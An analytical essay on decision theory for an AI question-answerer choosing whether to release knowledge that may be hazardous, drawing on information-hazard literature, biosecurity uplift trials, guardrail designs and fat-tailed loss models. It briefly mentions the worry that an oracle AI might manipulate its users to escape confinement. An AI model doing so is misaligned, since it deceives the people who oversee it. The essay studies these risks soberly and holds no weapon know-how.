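# Decision rules for releasing knowledge when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

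## The choice an AI answerer faces when the danger of an answer is unknown

Decision rules for releasing knowledge are fixed procedures for choosing whether to share true information that could do great good but could also help someone cause a catastrophe. Scientists, journal editors and governments have long faced this choice. The problem is more acute for an AI system that answers questions, because it may face the choice many times a day, on subjects where nobody has a sound estimate of the danger. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers several rules for such cases, and they can recommend opposite actions given the same facts.

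An "answerer" here means an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. Much of the literature calls it an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a confined system with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages, and notes that its answers might be dangerous in themselves. Confinement does not address that danger, because even a perfectly boxed system affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They worry that an oracle might manipulate its users to get out. Even if that problem were completely solved, an honest answerer could still give a true answer that one of its readers uses to build a weapon.

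*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual name for this danger, "information hazard", and defines it as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard", but a general idea without details can also be an "idea hazard" if a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. Bostrom also describes "attention hazards", in which someone merely points to a fact that is already public. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and a pointer shortens the search. An answerer therefore cannot justify every answer by saying that the material was already on the internet.

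Bostrom catalogued these harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of the same information. Calling a fact an information hazard therefore leaves open whether anyone should share it.

### Why a forecast is not enough

Suppose an answerer estimates a 5 per cent chance that a particular answer would lead to a mass-casualty attack. To decide whether to give it, the answerer also needs a decision rule, which takes the estimate as input and gives an action as output. Two answerers could agree on the 5 per cent, make no mistake about the facts, and still act differently because their rules differ. One might accept that chance for a cure that would save millions, while the other accepts no chance above 1 per cent for any benefit.

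In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a system that separates estimating risk from deciding whether to answer. One component, the Predictor, estimates how probable statements about the world are, and is trained to have no stake in the consequences of its predictions. A separate guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a specified harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer when the difference reaches a set threshold. People must specify the harm and decide how much added risk to tolerate. Bengio and colleagues treat both as normative choices that mathematics cannot make, so a more accurate Predictor would improve the risk estimates but would not determine the threshold.

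*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes that a committee of human reviewers fill in a five-part form for each restriction on hazardous research. One part covers how plausible and how large the harm is, and another records the chosen level of disclosure. Committee members could agree on the harm estimate and still disagree about the disclosure level.

The guardrail design is limited because it assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. It measures the harm that an answer adds compared with abstaining. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining itself carries risk need a separate analysis. Such settings are common in medicine.

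### Options, states and payoffs

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard form of a decision problem. The problem consists of a list of available actions, a list of "states of nature" (the ways the world might turn out to be, exactly one of which is true), and a payoff for each action in each state. A decision maker who knew the true state would take the action with the highest payoff in that state.

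The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital researcher asks an AI answerer for a manufacturing method that would make a family of scarce medicines cheap. The answerer has worked out the method but cannot tell whether the knowledge is benign or misusable. The knowledge is benign if nobody can use it to cause serious harm, and misusable if somebody can make a weapon with it and will do so once the method is released.

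The answerer can give the full answer, give a partial answer that explains the principle but leaves out the hardest step, or withhold, giving no substantive answer. Convergence Analysis, a research group, lists sharing only a subset of the information among the possible responses to information hazards, but warns that readers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. For this reason, the partial answer below still carries a loss.

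| Option | Knowledge is benign | Knowledge is misusable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | +300 | −600 |
| Partial answer | +150 | −180 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

*Invented payoffs, in thousands of lives saved (+) or lost (−) relative to withholding.*

Withholding scores zero in both columns because it is the baseline for the table's comparisons. If the knowledge is benign, withholding it still means that 300,000 people die whom the full answer would have saved, but the table shows these deaths only as a forgone gain. A different baseline would not change the differences between the options, though it might change which of them look like losses.

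Measuring against withholding also means that only what an answer changes counts for or against it. Convergence Analysis uses the term "counterfactual rarity" for how few other people already have the information or will soon find it. If a university were about to publish the same method next month, all the gains and losses in the first two rows would shrink towards zero.

In the table, the partial answer keeps half of the full answer's benefit but only 30 per cent of its loss, so no random mixture of answering fully and withholding can match it in both states. Tossing a coin between those two options, for example, would average +150 in the benign state, the same as the partial answer, but −300 in the misusable state (own calculation), compared with −180 for the partial answer.

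### How much the answerer does not know

In its technical sense, "risk" means that a decision maker knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Under deep uncertainty, the right model, the probabilities or the values of the outcomes are unknown or disputed. Dominitz and Manski note that having a list of possible states without probabilities is also called "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty". Energy planners use a five-level scale of uncertainty, and the invented example could fall at any level.

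| Level | What the answerer knows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, almost for certain | The method is benign |
| 2 | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | The chance that it is misusable is 1 in 20 |
| 3 | The possible outcomes, ranked by likelihood | Benign is likelier, by an unknown margin |
| 4 | The possible outcomes only | Either state could hold, and no odds are defensible |
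| 5 | Only some of the possible outcomes | Something happens that neither column describes |

Deep uncertainty begins at level 4. Level 5 poses a different kind of problem, because a decision maker cannot assign a payoff to an outcome that nobody has thought of. Decision theory requires the list of states in advance, so it deals with what Dominitz and Manski, borrowing a phrase, call known unknowns. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons persuaded Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and inspired a Japanese programme. The diplomats probably did not foresee that outcome.

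Gathering more data often will not make the probabilities known, because more data of the same kind will have the same gaps. Suppose historians compile 100 past releases of comparable knowledge, trace the outcomes of 60, and find misuse in 3 of those. The other 40 left no trail. If none of the 40 led to misuse, the overall rate is 3 per cent; if all of them did, it is 43 per cent. The numbers are again invented, but the reasoning is a method Dominitz and Manski describe for missing data. The width of the range equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, so ten thousand releases with the same proportion of gaps would leave a range just as wide.

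An analyst can always narrow the range to a single figure by making an assumption. If the untraced cases resemble the traced ones, the rate is 3 in 60, or 5 per cent. But weapons programmes try not to leave trails, so the assumption is least reliable for the cases that matter most. Manski calls the general pattern, in which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Even when a release is traced perfectly, nobody can observe what would have happened had the knowledge stayed secret.

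The answerer is left with a credible set, meaning the set of probabilities, or of whole theories of the world, that it refuses to rule out. For an answerer relying on those historical records alone, the set would contain every misuse rate from 3 to 43 per cent. (Bayesian statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a set of states to which someone assigns a high total subjective probability. Econometricians call the range that data and assumptions leave open an "identified set".) The credible set also includes theories about who could use the information. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same biological information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist has it but lacks the equipment. An answerer may be unable to rule out either the theory that only a state laboratory could use the method or the theory that a competent student could.

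Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite errors in deciding how much the set should include. One is "incredible certitude", which is confidence without a credible foundation, such as insisting on the 5 per cent. The other is that of the "nihilist", who disregards credible information and treats almost anything as possible. They concede that "credible" and "realistic" are vague words, and abstract decision theory does not make them precise.

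The −600 is also uncertain, because it stands for a range of possible disasters. For some kinds of knowledge, that range has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Human height has a thin tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a crowd of a thousand barely changes the crowd's average. Deaths from dangerous technology are different. Bostrom estimates that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people, and that an all-out nuclear exchange during the Cold War would have killed more than a billion civilians. One such exchange would kill more people than 5,000 repetitions of the two bombings (own calculation). A long record without the largest event can therefore look reassuring while providing almost no information about the average loss, which is infinite if the tail is fat enough.

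### Dominance, and why it rarely settles the matter

An option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so identifying dominated options requires no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski report a near consensus among researchers that a decision maker should discard dominated options, provided that finding them requires no resources.

The rule has some use for an answerer. Suppose the example had a fourth option, a loud refusal, in which the answerer declares that the method is real, powerful and too dangerous to describe. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. On that basis, the loud refusal might score 0 in the benign state, where it helps nobody, and −20 in the misusable state, where it prompts weapon makers to look for the method. Plain withholding scores the same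 in the benign state and higher in the misusable state, so the answerer can reject the loud refusal without estimating how likely misuse is.

Dominance eliminates none of the original three options. In the benign state, the full answer beats the partial answer, which beats withholding. The order reverses in the misusable state, so each option in any pair is better in one of the two states. This is the normal situation. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, wrote in 1967 that cases where a best rule exists are "rare and uninteresting".

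Even dominance depends on which states are listed. If an answerer wrongly left out the misusable state, the full answer would dominate every other option. If it left out the benign state, withholding would dominate instead. Adding a fanciful state, in which the loud refusal frightens every weapon maker into giving up, would mean that the loud refusal was no longer dominated. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that too small a list excludes options that deserve consideration, while too large a list retains bad ones.

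After ruling out the dominated options, a decision maker has to choose among the rest by assigning probabilities and averaging, by giving special weight to the worst state, or by considering how far each option could fall short of the best one. As Dominitz and Manski present it, decision theory does not rank any of these approaches as more intelligent than the others.

### What sets knowledge apart

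The payoff table leaves out features that distinguish releasing knowledge from opening a dam.

Released information may be forgotten or drift into obscurity, but Convergence Analysis notes that there is no real way to "un-share" it. Schatz's *Science publishing versus security* reports that John Marburger, then director of the White House science office, told a workshop on scientific publishing that governments can outlaw biological weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. An answerer that withholds information today can still release it next month, so delay has a value of its own. But delay can also have irreversible effects, because patients may die during that month.

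An answer given to one person can also reach everyone else. The reader can copy it, and the answerer will usually give the same reply to anyone who asks the same question, often with no way to check who is asking. In practice, the answerer is choosing a policy for all its readers. A thousand doctors using their own judgement would make scattered mistakes, while a mistake in the answerer's policy recurs in every conversation. The risk also depends on who the readers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, sharing easily discovered facts adds little risk, because they probably have those facts already. When there are many unskilled adversaries, publicising even such a fact can remove a hurdle that most of them would never have cleared. A system open to the public has to consider this larger group, though its benefits also reach everyone who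 asks.

Withholding knowledge also harms people, and the harm is hard to see. Investigators can trace a death from a weapon to its source, but when someone dies for lack of an unpublished treatment, the records attribute the death to the disease. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report from the US National Academies, quotes an earlier study on the value of free communication among scientists, which lets them test each other's findings and build on them. Secrecy prevents some of this work, and nobody keeps a list of the experiments that never took place. Automatic filters on AI systems can do similar harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) observes that a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could still create risk through what it excludes.

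Secrecy meant to guard against a danger can also make it harder to find out how large the danger is, as a case from 2013 shows. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and a journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no antitoxin yet existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, the missing sequence severely limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

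## Choosing by expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. The expected-value rule ranks all the options by this average and picks the highest. To use it, a decision maker needs a payoff for every option in every state and a probability for every state.

If the knowledge in the example has probability p of being misusable and 1 − p of being benign, the full answer has an expected value of 300(1 − p) − 600p, or 300 − 900p. The partial answer has an expected value of 150(1 − p) − 180p, or 150 − 330p. Withholding has an expected value of 0 for any p. The full answer therefore has the highest expected value when p is below 0.263, the partial answer when p is between 0.263 and 0.455, and withholding when p is above 0.455 (own calculation).

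These break-even points depend only on the ratio of gains to losses. Moving from the partial to the full answer gains 150 if the knowledge is benign and loses a further 420 if it is misusable, so the move raises expected value as long as the odds of misuse are below 150 to 420. If both losses in the table were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall to 0.034 and 0.077 (own calculation). Misjudging the size of the disaster can therefore matter as much as misjudging its probability, even when losses are not so extreme that their average is unstable or infinite.

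In the example, the historical records are consistent with a misuse rate anywhere from 3 to 43 per cent. At every rate in that range, either the full or the partial answer has a higher expected value than withholding. But the full answer is best at the low end and the partial answer at the high end, so the rule cannot choose between them without a single figure for the misuse rate.

### The case from consistency

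Maximising expected value makes sense for a casino because it plays many rounds, so its gains and losses average out. An answerer releases a particular method only once, so it needs another reason. The usual one is a set of theorems showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising an expected value.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known version in the 1940s, for gambles whose probabilities are known. They assumed that a chooser can rank any two gambles and that the ranking never runs in a circle. They also assumed continuity, which means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking for the sake of a better one. Someone who would accept no chance of human extinction, whatever the benefit, breaks this axiom. Their last axiom, independence, implies that an answerer that prefers the partial answer to withholding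 should also prefer a coin toss between the partial answer and some third outcome to a coin toss between withholding and that same outcome. A chooser who satisfies all four axioms acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility.

The scale does not have to be a count of lives. An answerer could give double weight to every life lost relative to withholding and still satisfy every axiom. It would then switch from the full to the partial answer at p = 0.152 and withhold above p = 0.294 (own calculation). But this weighting makes the baseline matter, because it treats deaths from a weapon as worse than deaths that withholding fails to prevent.

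In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given. His central assumption, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options lead to the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies this and his other postulates acts as if they had a single probability for every event and a utility scale. On this view an answerer can have a p without any data, because its p is whatever number its choices imply.

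Savage's theorem is a strong result about consistency, but it doesn't show that an answerer's probabilities are accurate. Suppose half of all such methods end up as weapons, but an answerer consistently acts on p = 0.01. It satisfies all of Savage's postulates, yet it gives the full answer every time and loses an average of 150,000 lives per release (own calculation).

Abraham Wald, another statistician, reached expected value through the idea of dominance. Under conditions that hold in the example, every option that no other option or random mixture dominates is the best choice for some assignment of probabilities. An option that is not best for any assignment is therefore dominated by another option or a mixture. If the partial answer saved only 80,000 lives in the benign state and still led to 180,000 deaths in the misusable one, neither the full answer nor withholding would dominate it.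 But giving the full answer 30 per cent of the time and otherwise withholding would save an average of 90,000 lives in the benign state and lead to an average of 180,000 deaths in the misusable one. This mixture dominates the weakened partial answer, which is not the best choice for any value of p (own calculation).

Wald's result is useful for ruling out wasteful options, but it doesn't determine which p an answerer should use. It rules out none of the three original options. Even an answerer that withholds because it considers only the worst outcome makes the choice that maximizes expected value at any p above 0.455.

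### Where a probability could come from

Base rates for hazardous knowledge leave the wide range already described, so analysts often turn to expert judgement to narrow it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) gained several hypothetical abilities.

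A median can hide wide disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles.

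An answerer also cannot use 0.3 per cent directly as p, because the forecasts cover every human-caused outbreak in a year, including laboratory accidents, while p is the chance that one particular method is misusable. The answerer needs to know how much difference its own answer makes.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closer to that, with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert estimates and comparable classes of event. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (own calculation), so the conclusion depends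 as much on the assumed severity as on the probability. How much AI helps attackers is also an assumption, and somebody has to measure it.

Calculating expected value requires estimates of both benefits and harms, but the benefits have had less attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected expert forecasts of harm in May and June 2026 and left the benefits to a later survey.

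### Evidence from uplift trials

Uplift is how much more people can do with AI help than without it. The most thorough public test of uplift is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

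Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

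People who had the models made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that the investigators tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis devised after the results were in. They estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is wide enough to change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker with only the internet would succeed with probability 0.2, and that the full answer multiplies this probability by the pooled ratio. The full answer then adds 0.084 to the chance of an attack. If p is this added chance, the full answer has a much higher expected value than the partial answer. At the top of the interval, the full answer adds 0.324, and the partial answer has the higher expected value (own calculation).

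Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Their 57 novices attempted problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they report, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy figures is nearer 3.5 (own calculation).

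The advantage of using language models disappeared on one set of tasks, for which everyone had received the key published paper. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, which the investigators treat as no difference. They suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature. If they are right, much of the uplift in such tasks comes from finding knowledge, and a model's answer adds less for a reader who already has the source.

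*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Neither study's result should therefore reassure someone answering questions for readers who include biology graduates.

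The laboratory result is also dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, choosing and joining the right pieces of DNA. They found that only 29 people in the language-model group had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The original coding had suggested that 56 chose correctly and that most of them then failed at the bench. Bad advice had therefore caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

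Newer trials do not yet fill the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but it acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the exercise is weak evidence of no effect. Beam's developer, Reflection, says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

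Even a perfect trial would measure only one of the many steps to a catastrophe. Somebody must want to cause one, obtain materials, complete the work undetected and release something that spreads. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. One of the trial's organisers adds, in a METR post (2026), that the trial directly addresses only the threat of novices doing laboratory work, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

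Parry and colleagues show that forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk depended only loosely on the results of a trial. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the language-model group to finish the core tasks. After learning that the true figure was 5 per cent, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of the 65 did not change their estimate. Asked to imagine a future trial with a fivefold uplift, they raised the estimate to 0.7 per cent. I would expect modest changes from people who think intent and materials matter more than skill, but the forecasts cannot show whether those people are right.

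### Equal weights for unknown states

If evidence does not supply p, an answerer might try the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die because the six faces are an obvious way to divide up the possible outcomes, but there is no obvious way to divide up the possible outcomes of releasing hazardous knowledge.

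With two states, benign and misusable, the principle gives p = 1/2. But the knowledge could be benign because the chemistry cannot produce a weapon, or because it can but nobody can get the necessary equipment. Listing these separately gives three states and p = 1/3. Adding the possibility that the resulting weapon would be too weak to do serious harm gives four states and p = 1/4.

| States listed | p | Full answer | Partial answer | Withholding | Choice |
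|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 benign, 1 misusable | 1/2 | −150 | −15 | 0 | Withholding |
| 2 benign, 1 misusable | 1/3 | 0 | +40 | 0 | Partial answer |
| 3 benign, 1 misusable | 1/4 | +75 | +67.5 | 0 | Full answer |

*Expected values in thousands of lives relative to withholding (own calculation).*

The answerer knows exactly the same things in each row, yet each row leads to a different action.

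Someone opposed to release could just as easily split the misusable state in two, separating weapons that only a government could build from weapons that a student could build, which would raise p to 2/3.

Another proposal is to favour simple hypotheses. Dominitz and Manski discuss a definition of machine intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who assign higher probabilities to simpler environments. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simplicity also seems unhelpful here, because "the method is benign" is no simpler than "the method is misusable".

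Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, also reject the principle of indifference. They think the answerer should start from its honest judgement and revise it as evidence arrives. This works when the evidence bears on the disputed point, because answerers with different starting beliefs then tend to converge. But there are no data to correct an opinion about the 40 untraced releases in the historical records, so the starting belief never gets revised. Dominitz and Manski argue that with missing data there is commonly little credible basis for choosing that belief.

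### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which many reasonable people violate Savage's postulates. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When the prize is the same, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Betting on red implies that red is more likely than black, while choosing "black or yellow" implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way. This pattern violates the sure-thing principle, but it is understandable, because people prefer bets whose odds they know.

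Suppose an answerer has good records showing that one in three methods of one type is misusable, but knows only that the rate for another type is between zero and two-thirds. If the answerer's best single estimate for the second type is also one in three, choosing by expected value means giving the partial answer to requests for either type. Somebody who wants more caution with the second type needs a rule that uses the whole range for p.

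Howard Raiffa, a defender of expected value, replied to Ellsberg that a gambler who dislikes the unknown mix can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then exactly one in three, the same as for red, so the unknown proportion gives no reason to avoid the bet. This works only if the gambler can bet on either colour. An answerer cannot do the same, because none of its options brings a benefit if the knowledge turns out to be misusable.

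### Cluelessness about the long run

So far the payoffs have been fixed and only p has been in doubt. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that the payoffs are far more uncertain than p, because we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's effects. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and which children are born, and the consequences spread for as long as there are people.

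Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 by separating two kinds of ignorance. Helping somebody across the road might lead to a future tyrant's birth, but so might failing to help, and nothing suggests that either is more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it reasonable to let such possibilities cancel out. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

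Hazardous knowledge seems to be of the complex kind. A generation of chemists might learn from a cheap manufacturing method and go on to make vaccines, or weapons. Secrecy might slow a weapons programme, or convince a rival government that there is something worth finding. No symmetry between these effects justifies assuming that they cancel out, and they need not be large to matter. At p = 0.05, giving the full answer is worth 255,000 more lives than withholding it, so an omitted long-run loss of 260,000 lives from answering would reverse the choice (own calculation).

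Bayesians reply that the answerer has to do something, and whatever it does implies an estimate of p. If it accepts the payoffs in the table and withholds, it acts as if p were above 0.455. It might as well state that figure so that others can challenge it. Writing down the implied numbers would also expose inconsistent decisions, such as withholding one method while releasing another with the same payoffs and no better evidence of safety.

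But an observer can infer only a range for p from one choice, and only if they already know how the answerer values the outcomes. If the answerer gives lives lost double weight, withholding implies a p above 0.294 instead. No single p is consistent with choices like those in Ellsberg's urn problem. When an answerer withholds, the observer cannot tell whether it thinks misuse is likely, gives extra weight to deaths from weapons, or never used a probability.

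## What fat tails do to expected value

The −600 in the payoff table is an average over disasters of very different sizes. Suppose that misuse always kills at least 200,000 people and that the toll has a fat tail, following a power law. The chance that the toll exceeds x thousand lives is then (200/x)^α for any x above 200, where α is the tail index. Doubling x cuts this chance to a quarter if α is 2, and to a half if α is 1.

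The average loss equals the area under the curve that shows the chance of exceeding each loss size. Below 200 that chance is 1, so the area there is 200. If α is above 1, the area beyond 200 is 200/(α − 1), which makes the average 200α/(α − 1). At 1 or below, the curve falls so slowly that the area, and therefore the average loss, is infinite.

Giving the full answer and withholding it have the same expected value when p = 300 / (300 + average loss). Because no disaster can kill more than the 8 billion people alive, the table also gives a capped version that excludes larger losses and scales up the remaining probabilities.

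| Tail index | Average loss, no cap | Break-even p | Average loss, capped | Break-even p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 600 | 0.33 | 597 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 1,056 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 2,200 | 0.12 | 1,437 | 0.17 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 2,120 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0 | 40,000 | 0.007 |

*Losses in thousands of lives (own calculation).*

An index of 1.5 reproduces the original 600. Lowering it to 1.1 nearly quadruples the uncapped average but raises the median disaster only from 317,000 deaths to 376,000 (own calculation), because the increase in the average comes from extremely rare disasters. At 1.1, about a third of the uncapped average comes from disasters that would kill more people than are alive, which is why the cap makes such a difference.

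Records of past disasters would rarely be enough to determine the tail index. With 50 recorded disasters, an estimate of 1.1 would have a margin of error of about 0.3 (own calculation), so the true average could be modest or infinite. The invented historical records contain only three traced cases of misuse.

When the average loss is infinite, expected value favours withholding at any p above zero, even one in a trillion. It also cannot rank the full answer against the partial one. If the partial answer still causes 30 per cent of the full answer's deaths, its average loss is 30 per cent of infinity, which is also infinite. Minimax regret has a related problem, because regret has no upper limit if harm has none.

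### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The power law above was an assumption, but Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails arise even without this assumption, because nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. He called this result the dismal theorem.

In Weitzman's model, consumption is 1 in the present and an unknown amount C in the future. Society values consumption by a power utility function, C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), which grows without limit as C approaches zero. Apart from a discount for time, the amount society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is the average of C^(−η) over all possible values of C, weighted by probability.

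Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that C^(−η) becomes e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average of C^(−η) is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). This number is finite, and economists use it routinely.

But nobody knows s. Suppose researchers infer it from n observations, starting from a prior that weights each value of s in proportion to s^(−k). To predict Y, they must average over all the bell curves, narrow and wide, that the data leave possible. The average is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Far from the middle, its density falls only as Y^(−(n + k)).

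As Y becomes more negative, its probability shrinks as a power of |Y| while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power-law decline, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More observations thin the tail by raising the exponent, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them.

The same mathematics applies to an answerer that simply counts deaths. Suppose the logarithm of the death toll from misuse follows a bell curve, with a median toll of 300,000. If its standard deviation is 1, the average toll is about 495,000. At 2 the average is 2.2 million, at 3 it is 27 million, and at 4 it is 894 million. A 1 per cent chance that the standard deviation is 4 adds almost 9 million deaths to the overall average (own calculation). With Weitzman's prior and no cap on deaths, the overall average is infinite, even though this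 answerer has no aversion to risk.

Weitzman knew that he could remove the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. With η = 2 and that value set at 1,000 times yearly consumption per head, he calculated that society should give up about 83 per cent of consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If the value is 100 times consumption, the same formula gives 33 per cent (own calculation). Nobody has a good way to choose between 100 and 1,000. By Weitzman's theorem, for any fixed amount of data, the value of that future unit of consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises.

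He allowed an exception for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the damage. Genetically modified crops were one example, since countless combinations of genes have already arisen through evolution and none has produced a plant that overruns the rest. That history gives little reassurance about weapons, because people design them to do harm.

### What the critics dispute

Infinite willingness to pay for one more unit of future consumption does not mean that society should give up everything. Several economists had raised this objection, which Millner (2013) reviews in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. If society can move consumption into the future with certainty, it should move a substantial amount and then stop, because a guaranteed reserve keeps future consumption away from zero. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that such a safe transfer exists. If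 every available policy leaves some chance of ruin, the infinity can return for all of them.

In the invented example, withholding is the safe transfer only because the table scores it as zero. If weapon makers might find the method by themselves, every option could have an infinite expected loss, and the rule could no longer rank them. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that a tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. An asteroid that nobody can deflect is irrelevant to policy, however terrible it would be. The payoff table already includes only what an answer changes, but that helps less when the answer makes misuse slightly more likely, because even a small share of an infinite loss is infinite.

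Another dispute concerns whether the tail is as fat as Weitzman supposed. Nordhaus (2009) concluded in his first reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not cover a wide range of uncertain situations. Millner adds that the result depends on the prior for s. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives an exponential prior, and Millner says the resulting distribution has a thin tail, meaning only that the tail falls faster than any power. With a bell curve for Y the overall average is still infinite, because the average for a given s rises as e^(η²s²/2) for large s while the exponential prior falls only as e^(−s) (own calculation). A finite average requires a much firmer belief that s is not large, and someone ignorant of s has no basis for that belief.

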